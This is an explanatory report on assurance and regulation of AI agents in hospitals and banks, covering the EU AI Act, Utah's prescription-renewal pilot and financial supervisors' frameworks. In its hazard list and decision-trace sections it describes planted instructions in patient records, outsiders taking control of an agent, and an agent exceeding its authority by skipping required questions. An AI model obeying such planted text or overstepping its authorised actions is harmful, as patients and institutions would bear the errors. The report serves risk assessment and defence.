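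Al-Refai and colleagues want a similar graded scheme for agents in critical systems. They also point to ISO 21448, a standard for automated driving functions. It emphasises defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, detecting when the system has left them and then switching to a safe fallback. The accounts agent, for example, might be meant to handle only invoices in pounds from known suppliers for less than £5,000. If an invoice arrived in dollars, the agent would put it in a queue for a person.

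AIUC suggests measures that could help set the level, such as the largest sum an agent can move, how fast it can move money, how many sensitive records it can open, and how long staff would need to detect and reverse a mistake. By those measures, an agent that drafts replies to suppliers would need far less evidence than one that pays them.

At level A, aviation engineers have to show that their tests exercise every condition in the code and that each condition can affect the outcome. A hospital could apply this standard to the payment gateway, but not to the language model, which has no list of conditions to test. For the model, the hospital would have to rely on samples of behaviour.

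### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed general law on these matters. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act calls the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name the "provider", and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
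|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months |

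According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, which reproduces the current text, the logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. The Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people at a distance by bodily features such as the face. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that providers of other systems have to use their own risk assessments to work out what to log. A provider that had not identified the relevant risk could therefore leave out the source of an account number, the detail needed to explain the glove payment.

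*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Such logs can omit who delegated a task and how a person exercised oversight. This reads Article 12 more strictly than its wording requires, but it fits the accounts example, where an entry of only "approved" does not show what the manager saw.

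Six months of logs would have been enough to investigate the Medicare breach, but could be too little to investigate a poisoned memory or a tampered model. A deployer only has to keep the logs it controls. If the agent runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital may have no logs and need a contract that gives it access to them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions keep these logs with the documents they hold under financial services law.

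The European Commission's *Article 14* calls for a stop button and also requires that the people in charge be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on that output too much. A provider can show an inspector that the button exists far more easily than it can show that a tired clerk would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes testing oversight as a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which cost more and depend on the setting. Anthropic's planted commands are an example of such an experiment, and a bank could run its own with fake payments.

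### Which uses are high-risk

The duties do not cover every agent in a hospital or bank. The Future of Life Institute reproduces Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not.

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
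| Assessing a person's risk or setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Deciding who qualifies for public health care benefits | Yes |
| Flagging possible fraud in applications for sickness benefit | Yes |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Handling health insurance claims | No |
| Lending to investors against their securities | No |
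| Transcribing emergency calls without rating their urgency | No |

The list mainly covers decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services. It does not include paying suppliers, so none of the four duties would normally apply to the accounts agent, however much money it could lose. An agent that renews prescriptions could come under the Act in another way, if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and the device needs an outside assessment.

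Small differences in the task can change whether a system counts as high-risk. A chatbot that gives a case handler facts about an applicant for health care benefits, such as their age, can qualify for an exemption. If it answers legal questions about whether the applicant is eligible, it is high-risk, even though the case handler makes the decision.

Draft guidelines from the European Commission deal with agents more directly, although their examples are not exhaustive. According to the law firm Freshfields, regulators would assess connected systems together if they share a purpose, so a bank could not avoid the rules by having one agent gather an applicant's data and another recommend a decision. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, warns that a general-purpose agent may count as high-risk unless its instructions and marketing consistently exclude high-risk uses. Both firms advise companies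 on compliance, so they benefit when clients take the rules seriously.

Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems for credit scoring and insurance pricing can assess their own compliance before they sell the system, without an outside assessor.

### When the duties apply

None of the four duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26, so the duties themselves stay the same.

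The high-risk rules will cover systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. It is unclear whether replacing the model would count as a significant design change. If it does, most agents will probably come under the rules quite soon, but some firms might keep an old, less secure model to avoid them.

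The main official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first such standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

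Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly buy time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who wants stricter rules could also object to the delay, since firms are installing agents now.

### Singapore, the United States and the logging standard

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before using it, to make named people accountable, to test and monitor it, and to tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, so a Singaporean hospital could use it to set the accounts agent's limits but would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

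In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for evidence on the security of agents in January 2026. In February it published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. NIST began developing guidance with these documents, which were not binding. The work is directly relevant to the shared login that defeated the hospital's assurance case.

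The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the draft stage by 2025. It could give suppliers and hospitals a common way to describe logged events. In October 2026, the only harmonised standard under the AI Act covered quality management, so following ISO/IEC 24970 did not give a provider a presumption of compliance.

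### Does assurance make systems safer?

The most serious criticism is that people produce the documents instead of making the system safe. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that firms point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP, a professional association that sells training in AI governance, would look instead for a named reviewer with authority to act, a defined trigger for intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

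A written safety case can fail badly. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire and had left many hazards unresolved. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An independent adviser had approved the work without reading the reports behind it.

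The evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents is limited. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Serious leaks later became less common, but operators also changed their equipment and management, and other rules changed at about the same time. There seems to be no controlled comparison of accident rates with and without assurance cases, and one would be hard to run because serious accidents are rare.

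A case can still be useful if it exposes a weakness before an accident, as when the auditor found the shared login. It is less likely to do this if its writers only want approval. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. For the accounts agent, the hospital could give a second team the agent's permissions and a week to try to get £1 into an unapproved account.

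## What would assurance of a health care agent involve?

In January 2026 the US state of Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions. The agent's developer, Doctronic, eventually wants it to send renewals to pharmacies without a physician checking each one first. To rely on such an agent, a regulator would need good evidence that it renews a drug only when a careful clinician with the patient's full record would. The pilot has produced some of that evidence.

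### How the Utah pilot works

The state and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months. In return, the agent may only renew a drug that a licensed clinician has prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, and patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

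A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. Software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a network with records of what US pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician. Otherwise, the agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests, and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

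| Phase | Patients | Physician review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals and the state's approval before it moves to phase 2. The state also removed two drugs, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches).

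Accounts of phase 2 contradict each other. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic will check a 10% sample, not every decision. If the agent made a serious error in one of every 200 renewals, a full review of 1,000 renewals would find about five errors, while a 10% sample would most likely find none.

The first term ran to October 2026, with no automatic extension. That month the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

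### The first results

Fierce Healthcare reports results for the first five months, all from phase 1. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The agent referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

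At those rates, 10,000 requests would produce 7,200 recommended renewals. The first physician would hold back about 650 of them, and neither physician would support about 220. Another 870 patients would wait for a physician unnecessarily.

These figures may overstate the agent's performance. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations. A second physician saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The sample was also small. If it had contained 200 recommendations, 3% would be six cases, and the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%.

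A more serious problem is that the physicians judged each case from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know about it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other, but two physicians who read the same incomplete summary can easily agree and both be wrong.

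After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit, but the state judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users. The state has started an independent evaluation.

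### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a fair defence of phase 1, but it does not support moving to phase 2, when the patient may collect the drug before a physician reviews the renewal. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

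The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, objected to treating agreement rates as proof of safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the agent misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works less well for some groups of patients. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, also questioned the thin performance data but argued against dismissing the pilot "out of hand", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

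### A hazard list

An assessor can start with the ways the agent could hurt a patient, then ask what prevents each one and what evidence shows that the safeguard works.

| Hazard | Example | Safeguard | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient or dose | The software misreads 5 mg as 50 mg | Match the label with the dispensing record | Tests with blurred, old and borrowed labels |
| Drug that another doctor has stopped | The pharmacy record still lists it | Check the full health record | Comparison with hospital records |
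| Missed interaction | A patient on a blood thinner has started taking ibuprofen | Fixed questions, with any "yes" going to a physician | Simulated patients who volunteer little |
| Planted text | An imported record contains a hidden instruction | Software that blocks any drug or dose not already verified | Attacks by testers who can adapt |
| Changed answers | A refused patient tries again and hides a symptom | Link all requests by the same person | Repeated test requests |
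| Emergency | A patient mentions black stools, a sign of internal bleeding | Immediate contact with a clinician | Timed drills, including at night |

The second hazard is probably the hardest to control with a dispensing record alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that such a record may lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, pregnancy and notes from a hospital stay. It acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

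The state nevertheless decided not to require access to the full record, partly because pharmacists and busy clinics often renew drugs without it. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and record why any patient declines both. Fuller records would reduce the risk of renewing a drug that had been stopped, but they would also expose the agent to more text written by other people. In Lee and colleagues' tests of medical chatbots, planted text nearly always produced unsafe advice. A hospital that connects its agent to more records therefore needs stronger limits on what the agent can send.

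As a simple limit, software outside the model could block any renewal that differs from the last verified prescription in drug, strength or daily dose. This would stop a planted instruction from introducing a new drug, but the agent could still renew an old one that has become dangerous, so some drugs need their own rules. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the memorandum proposes questions about bleeding before every renewal, a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file.

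However, the memorandum is inconsistent about laboratory tests. It defends the drug list partly by saying that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. An assessor should ask why each drug is on the list instead of relying on a general description.

### A silent trial before the agent acts

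In a silent trial, a system handles real cases but nobody acts on its output. Patients would answer the agent's questions, and a clinician with the full health record would then decide on the renewal without seeing the agent's decision. A separate panel would judge all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which decision came from the agent.

Phase 1 in Utah protects patients, but it is not a silent trial because the physicians see the agent's recommendation before they decide. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists did much worse when they saw a wrong suggestion. A blinded clinician with a fuller record could also find problems that the agent never asked about.

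Ordinary cases would still contain few of the rarest hazards. If one patient in 500 asks for a drug that a hospital recently stopped, a sample of 250 cases has about a 60% chance of including no such patient. Researchers would therefore need to add several hundred simulated patients with known dangers. They should also run each saved case several times, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a clinical agent can place different orders for identical inputs.

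If an agent made no serious errors in 250 renewals, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The mix of drugs also matters, because the heart and blood pressure drugs on Utah's list include both amlodipine, a common treatment that requires little blood testing, and furosemide, which can upset the body's salt balance. If most of the 250 renewals in that group were for amlodipine, they would provide little evidence about the agent's error rate with furosemide.

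### Staged release and patient outcomes

After a silent trial, a hospital could let the agent act with a physician's approval, then with a review soon afterwards, and finally with spot checks. Each stage needs a pass mark and a condition for stopping, both agreed in advance. Doctronic's safety plan lists measures such as approval and agreement rates but sets no pass marks for them. The state says that agents in its pilots must ordinarily reach a specified agreement rate before moving to the next stage.

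Approval rates are a poor target. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many referrals too cautious. Some patients would then wait less, but an agent that refers fewer safe cases may also refer fewer dangerous ones. The hospital should rerun the simulated dangerous cases after any such change.

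Agreement with physicians is also only a proxy for patient outcomes. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who starts bleeding will probably go to an emergency department, not back to the website. A better system would contact patients after a week and a month, check hospital admissions and deaths, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions elsewhere.

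Privacy rules can make that comparison harder. In October 2026 the state signed an agreement for an agent that treats mild acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets outside auditors see individual cases only after the company removes identifying details. The auditors could not tell which patients later became ill unless someone linked the cases with hospital records before the company removed those details.

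### What the decision trace must add

Suppose a hospital stops a patient's lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, because the patient's kidneys are failing. Ten days later the patient asks the agent for more, and it renews the prescription for 90 days. Perhaps the physicians who wrote the agent's protocol never told it to ask about hospital stays, in which case the agent did what it was authorised to do. An outsider may have planted a note saying that the hospital had restarted the drug. Or the agent may have exceeded its authority by skipping a required question.

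An ordinary medical record might show the same renewal in all three cases. The decision trace has to add the details that distinguish them.

| Ordinary record | What the trace adds |
|---|---|
| Lisinopril, 10 mg, 90 days | The photograph, what the software read from it and the reply from Surescripts |
| "No new problems" | The exact question the patient saw and the exact answer |
| Physician's name | Whether the physician approved this renewal or only the general protocol, and what the screen showed |
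| Date | The versions of the model, protocol and drug list |
| Usually nothing | Skipped questions, missing records, failed checks and earlier refusals |

The fourth row of the trace would let investigators find every other patient affected by the same faulty protocol. The last row would show whether the agent had tried to get the hospital's notes and failed, or had never tried.

In its agreement with Utah, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and provide "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". But the state also excuses the agent from telehealth providers' usual duty to create medical records and make them available to patients. A detailed log on Doctronic's computers would help Doctronic investigate, but the patient's next doctor also needs to know what the agent prescribed and why.

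### US device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for its advice without relying mainly on the software. It must also work from ordinary medical information, not scans or signals such as heart traces. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance so that software offering a single recommendation could avoid the agency's requirements if only one option made clinical sense.

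An agent that deals directly with patients and sends renewals to a pharmacy does not fit this exemption well. In phase 1, Doctronic could argue that its agent advises a physician. That argument largely fails in phase 2, even though the software may be identical. The software's legal status could therefore depend on how the company uses it, much as a new login changed the assurance case for the accounts agent.

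The FDA seems unlikely to treat the agent as a device soon. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. If the FDA did treat the agent as a device, its December 2024 guidance would let the maker submit a plan for future changes. That would suit a product whose model changes every few months, if the maker could say beforehand what would change and how it would test the result.

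### US privacy rules and the cost of missing logs

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires organisations to have ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It does not list the fields a log must contain, so an organisation could record that an agent opened a file without recording which instruction led it to do so.

The law's breach rule gives organisations a strong reason to keep more records. If someone sees or uses patient data without permission, the law presumes a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. To show this, it must consider how sensitive the data was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

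Suppose an outsider controls an agent with access to 10,000 patient records for one afternoon. If reliable logs show that it opened 40, the hospital can notify only those 40 patients. Without such logs, it may have to notify all 10,000, the federal health department and the media within 60 days of discovering the breach. Storing the logs would almost certainly cost less than these extra notifications.

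HIPAA applies to care providers only if they carry out certain transactions electronically, mostly with insurers. So a service that took only cash for renewals might fall outside it, though other privacy rules could still apply. Doctronic says its security exceeds HIPAA's requirements.

### Safety standards in England

England already requires something close to an assurance case for health software in publicly funded care. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the software. Both require a hazard log, a written clinical safety case and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. The manufacturer rates each hazard by its severity and likelihood. The hospital then has to consider its own setting, because referring a patient to a physician does little for safety if no physician is on duty.

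These standards suit the hazard list well, but the versions issued in 2018 predate agents built on language models. They do not specify how many simulated patients to test or how to show that an agent resists planted text. They also would not normally apply to an agent that a patient uses privately. English hospitals could not simply copy Utah's phase 2, because UK medicines law requires a qualified professional to issue a prescription.

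The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and officials work out how to test AI medical devices. It opened in 2024, and in October 2025 the MHRA chose seven technologies for its second phase, including AI note-taking. Taking part does not mean a technology has been approved. Utah's programme goes much further by suspending rules while an agent treats real patients. This can produce evidence from ordinary use sooner, but patients bear more of the risk.

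### Who is the practitioner?

Device regulators examine products and licensing boards discipline people, but an agent that renews prescriptions is a product that does some of a clinician's work. The main legal concern, according to Dinsmore, is whether the agent is practising medicine. Utah addresses this by putting a licensed physician's name on every renewal.

According to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". This seems to contradict the October 2025 agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. A patient could still sue, and Doctronic must have insurance or be able to pay claims itself. But if a harmful renewal is issued in a physician's name, the physician might never see it and might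 face no professional discipline for it.

Doctronic's terms of service once said that the company could not be liable for malpractice and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called for changes, and the later acne agreement forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its agent's output.

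### Trials of clinical agents

There is much more evidence on AI that advises clinicians than on agents that act. Doctronic's proposal relies on a 2025 study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's system gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99.2%. Deseret News (2026) repeated the company's 99% figure when the state announced the pilot. But both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent-care visits are a poor test of how well a system decides whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

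In a larger study, also from 2025, Penda Health and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without an AI adviser over 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics that Penda runs in Nairobi. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the adviser. But patients did not report clearly better results. The clinicians made every decision, so the study supports using AI as a second check more than letting it act alone.

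PhysicianBench did require agents to carry out the work, but its tasks were harder and more varied than renewals, and no patient depended on the result. Utah's pilot is closer to the intended use than any of these, but its published results don't include a comparison group or patient outcomes.

### The harm of delay

Waiting for better evidence can also hurt patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled. Some of that difficulty comes from the price of the drug, which the agent does not reduce. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient there can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

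Faster decisions can help even when software does something riskier than a renewal. A small US trial from 2023 included 32 adults with diabetes who were starting or adjusting insulin. Half used a voice assistant that changed their dose under a clinician's protocol. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for the other group. The assistant followed fixed rules, so the trial is better evidence for automation within strict limits than for agents in general.

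Whether an imperfect agent does more good than harm depends on who uses it. Suppose, as an invented example, that in every 1,000 prescription renewals the agent wrongly approves 20 more than a clinician would, and that one of those 20 mistakes causes serious harm. Suppose also that running out of a drug seriously harms one patient in 100. The agent would then have to prevent 100 interruptions per 1,000 renewals to offset the harm it causes. If 22% of its users would otherwise have run out, it would prevent about two serious harms for each one it caused, but if only 5% would have, it would cause twice as much harm as it prevented.

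Utah could find out which is closer to the truth by asking patients whether they have a clinician, how many days of medicine they have left and what they would have done without the agent. According to the memorandum, nobody yet knows how much the patients who choose the service differ from others. The patients with the most to gain may also be the riskiest to treat, because people without a regular doctor are more likely to have out-of-date records.

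There are other ways to prevent a gap in treatment besides using an agent. Utah already lets pharmacists supply many drugs for up to 30 days in an emergency without a new prescription, and doctors can write longer prescriptions. Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article saying that annual renewals can save physicians two hours a day. But longer prescriptions mean fewer visits, and Mello warns that patients who renew without seeing a physician lose a chance for preventive care.

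A 30-day renewal, with a video appointment before it runs out, would be a reasonable compromise for many patients without a doctor. They would not run out of medication immediately, and a clinician could correct a mistake within weeks instead of after 90 days. Utah would have to make sure enough appointments were available, or the same patients would run out a month later.

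## What would assurance of a financial agent involve?

Utah's officials had to work out what a prescription agent should record. Securities regulators settled much of what trading firms must record long before anyone used agents, so an assessor can start from records that firms already keep. These records show clearly what happened in a market, but they contain much less about why a program acted.

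### What market records already show

| Record | Who makes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail (US) | Brokers and exchanges | Each order in stocks and listed options, from its arrival through any change or cancellation to the trade |
| Broker-dealer books (US) | Brokers | The terms of each order, the account, the times, who entered it, and business messages |
| Transaction reports (EU) | Investment firms | The person or algorithm that decided on the trade, and the one that carried it out |
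| Algorithm change records (EU) | Firms that trade by algorithm | Each major change to the software, who made it and who approved it |

US brokers must keep order records and business messages for at least three years. Since 2023 they have been able to keep them either in storage that nobody can alter or in a system that logs every change and deletion.

The market crash of 6 May 2010 shows how investigators use such records. US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, took almost five months to publish a full explanation. They found that a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs bought and resold contracts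 among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which gives investigators most of the data by the next morning. It covers stocks and options but not futures, so the sale that set off the crash would still be missing. Order data also cannot show why the fund company made the sale. It was protecting itself against a fall in shares it already owned, which investigators could learn only from the company.

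Suppose a broker's agent reads that a drug company's factory has burned down, and sells $2 million of the company's shares. The market records would show the account, the time, the price and, in Europe, a code for the algorithm. They would look the same whether a manager had ordered the sale, a thief had planted a false report, or the agent had misread a true one. The broker's stored messages might include the manager's instruction. It is less clear that US rules on business messages cover a web page the agent opened.

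Something similar happened in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in value, and many people blamed programs that traded on the news. Order records could show who sold in those minutes, but not which sellers' programs had read the post.

The European code for an algorithm has a further weakness when the algorithm is an agent. A firm must use a different code for each set of software or trading strategy. Editing one sentence of an agent's instructions doesn't change the software and may not change the strategy, so two quite different agents could trade under one code.

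In parts of its June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board proposed recording the agent's reasoning as a remedy. AIUC objects that such reasoning is unreliable, as the Board acknowledges in an annex, and wants firms to rely instead on records of what the agent read and did. In the case of the drug company's shares, those records would include the false report.

### How the United States came to its position

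From 2011, federal guidance told banks in the United States to have someone independent check any model that drove important decisions, such as a credit-scoring model. Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve calls the same guidance SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks had no equivalent federal guidance for checking an agent that moves money.

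The regulators said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. They said they would not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance, even for models the guidance does cover.

Even so, every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve now included questions about AI, according to a Reuters report based on three unnamed people and cited in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). Examiners asked what technical limits banks placed on their systems, who had the power to step in, whether anyone could shut a system down, and whether AI tools were drawing on data they were not authorised to use. The agencies treated this mostly as fact-finding and did not prescribe any practice.

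On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a written framework, Bulletin 2026-54, which calls AI "super intelligence" throughout. OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the term covers everything previously called AI, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites a presidential order from the autumn. The OCC also says that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed and approved the text.

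The table applies the framework's six pillars to an agent that repairs failed business payments, for example by finding the right account number and resending the payment. The questions draw on the summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Pillar | What an examiner might ask about the agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which payments may it repair, and which systems may it open? |
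| Risk | What would a wrong payment cost, and could the bank reverse it? |
| Control | Which actions need approval, and how wide are its permissions? |
| Oversight | Which executive is accountable, and does monitoring look for rare but serious errors? |
| Resilience | How would the bank suspend the agent and keep payments moving? |
| Assurance | Which tests, records and audits show that the controls still work? |

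The OCC tells examiners to judge a system by what could go wrong and how much it can do unsupervised, not by how advanced it is. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach is sensible, and it means a bank cannot argue that its payment agent needs little scrutiny because it runs on a small, old model.

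The framework does not bind banks, and they are not even expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). In practice this may make little difference. Banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), and a bank that knows the examiner's questions will usually prepare answers. But a bank that answers badly has not broken the framework, so to force a change the OCC would have to rely on some other rule or on its general power to act against unsafe practices.

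### Canada, Britain, Singapore and the European Union

| Authority | Approach | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (OSFI) | Bulletin on generative and agentic AI, July 2026 | Advice tied to existing guidelines |
| United Kingdom | Existing rules on models, resilience and senior managers | Binding in part, but not specific to agents |
| Singapore (Monetary Authority) | Guidelines on AI risk, including agents, proposed in November 2025 | Guidance |
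| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025 | Binding, but not specific to agents |
| Financial Stability Board | 12 sound practices, 2026 | None |

Canada's advice is the most practical for someone setting up an agent. OSFI suggests giving each agent its own identity, access only for as long as a task requires, and a list of the tools it may use. Banks would review those permissions regularly and require approval for high-impact actions. OSFI also refers banks to its guideline on model risk, whereas the US agencies excluded agents from theirs. A Canadian bank therefore has a better idea than a US bank of who should check an agent before it is deployed.

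Britain relies largely on holding executives accountable. Under its senior managers regime, a named executive answers to regulators for each main area of a bank and cannot pass that duty to software. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests. Singapore's more specific proposal would have firms keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it.

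The European resilience law covers all the computer systems a financial firm depends on, so it applies to agents without mentioning them. A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must also keep a register of its technology suppliers and a plan for leaving any that support an important function. If a bank's payment agent failed badly, these duties would apply whether the cause was a thief, a faulty update or a mistake by the agent.

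Four hours is enough time for a firm to report that something has gone wrong, but usually not enough to find out why, so its first report may have to leave the cause open. The final report is due a month later, and its quality is limited by the records the firm kept.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) work is the broadest and has the least legal force. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers a "menu" that firms can adapt to their size and to the importance of each use. The FSB (2026) acknowledged when announcing the document that it was not meant to address the newest risks from the most capable models. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the consultation recommends limiting helper agents' permissions as tightly as the main agent's, and changing permissions in real time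 if an agent behaves oddly.

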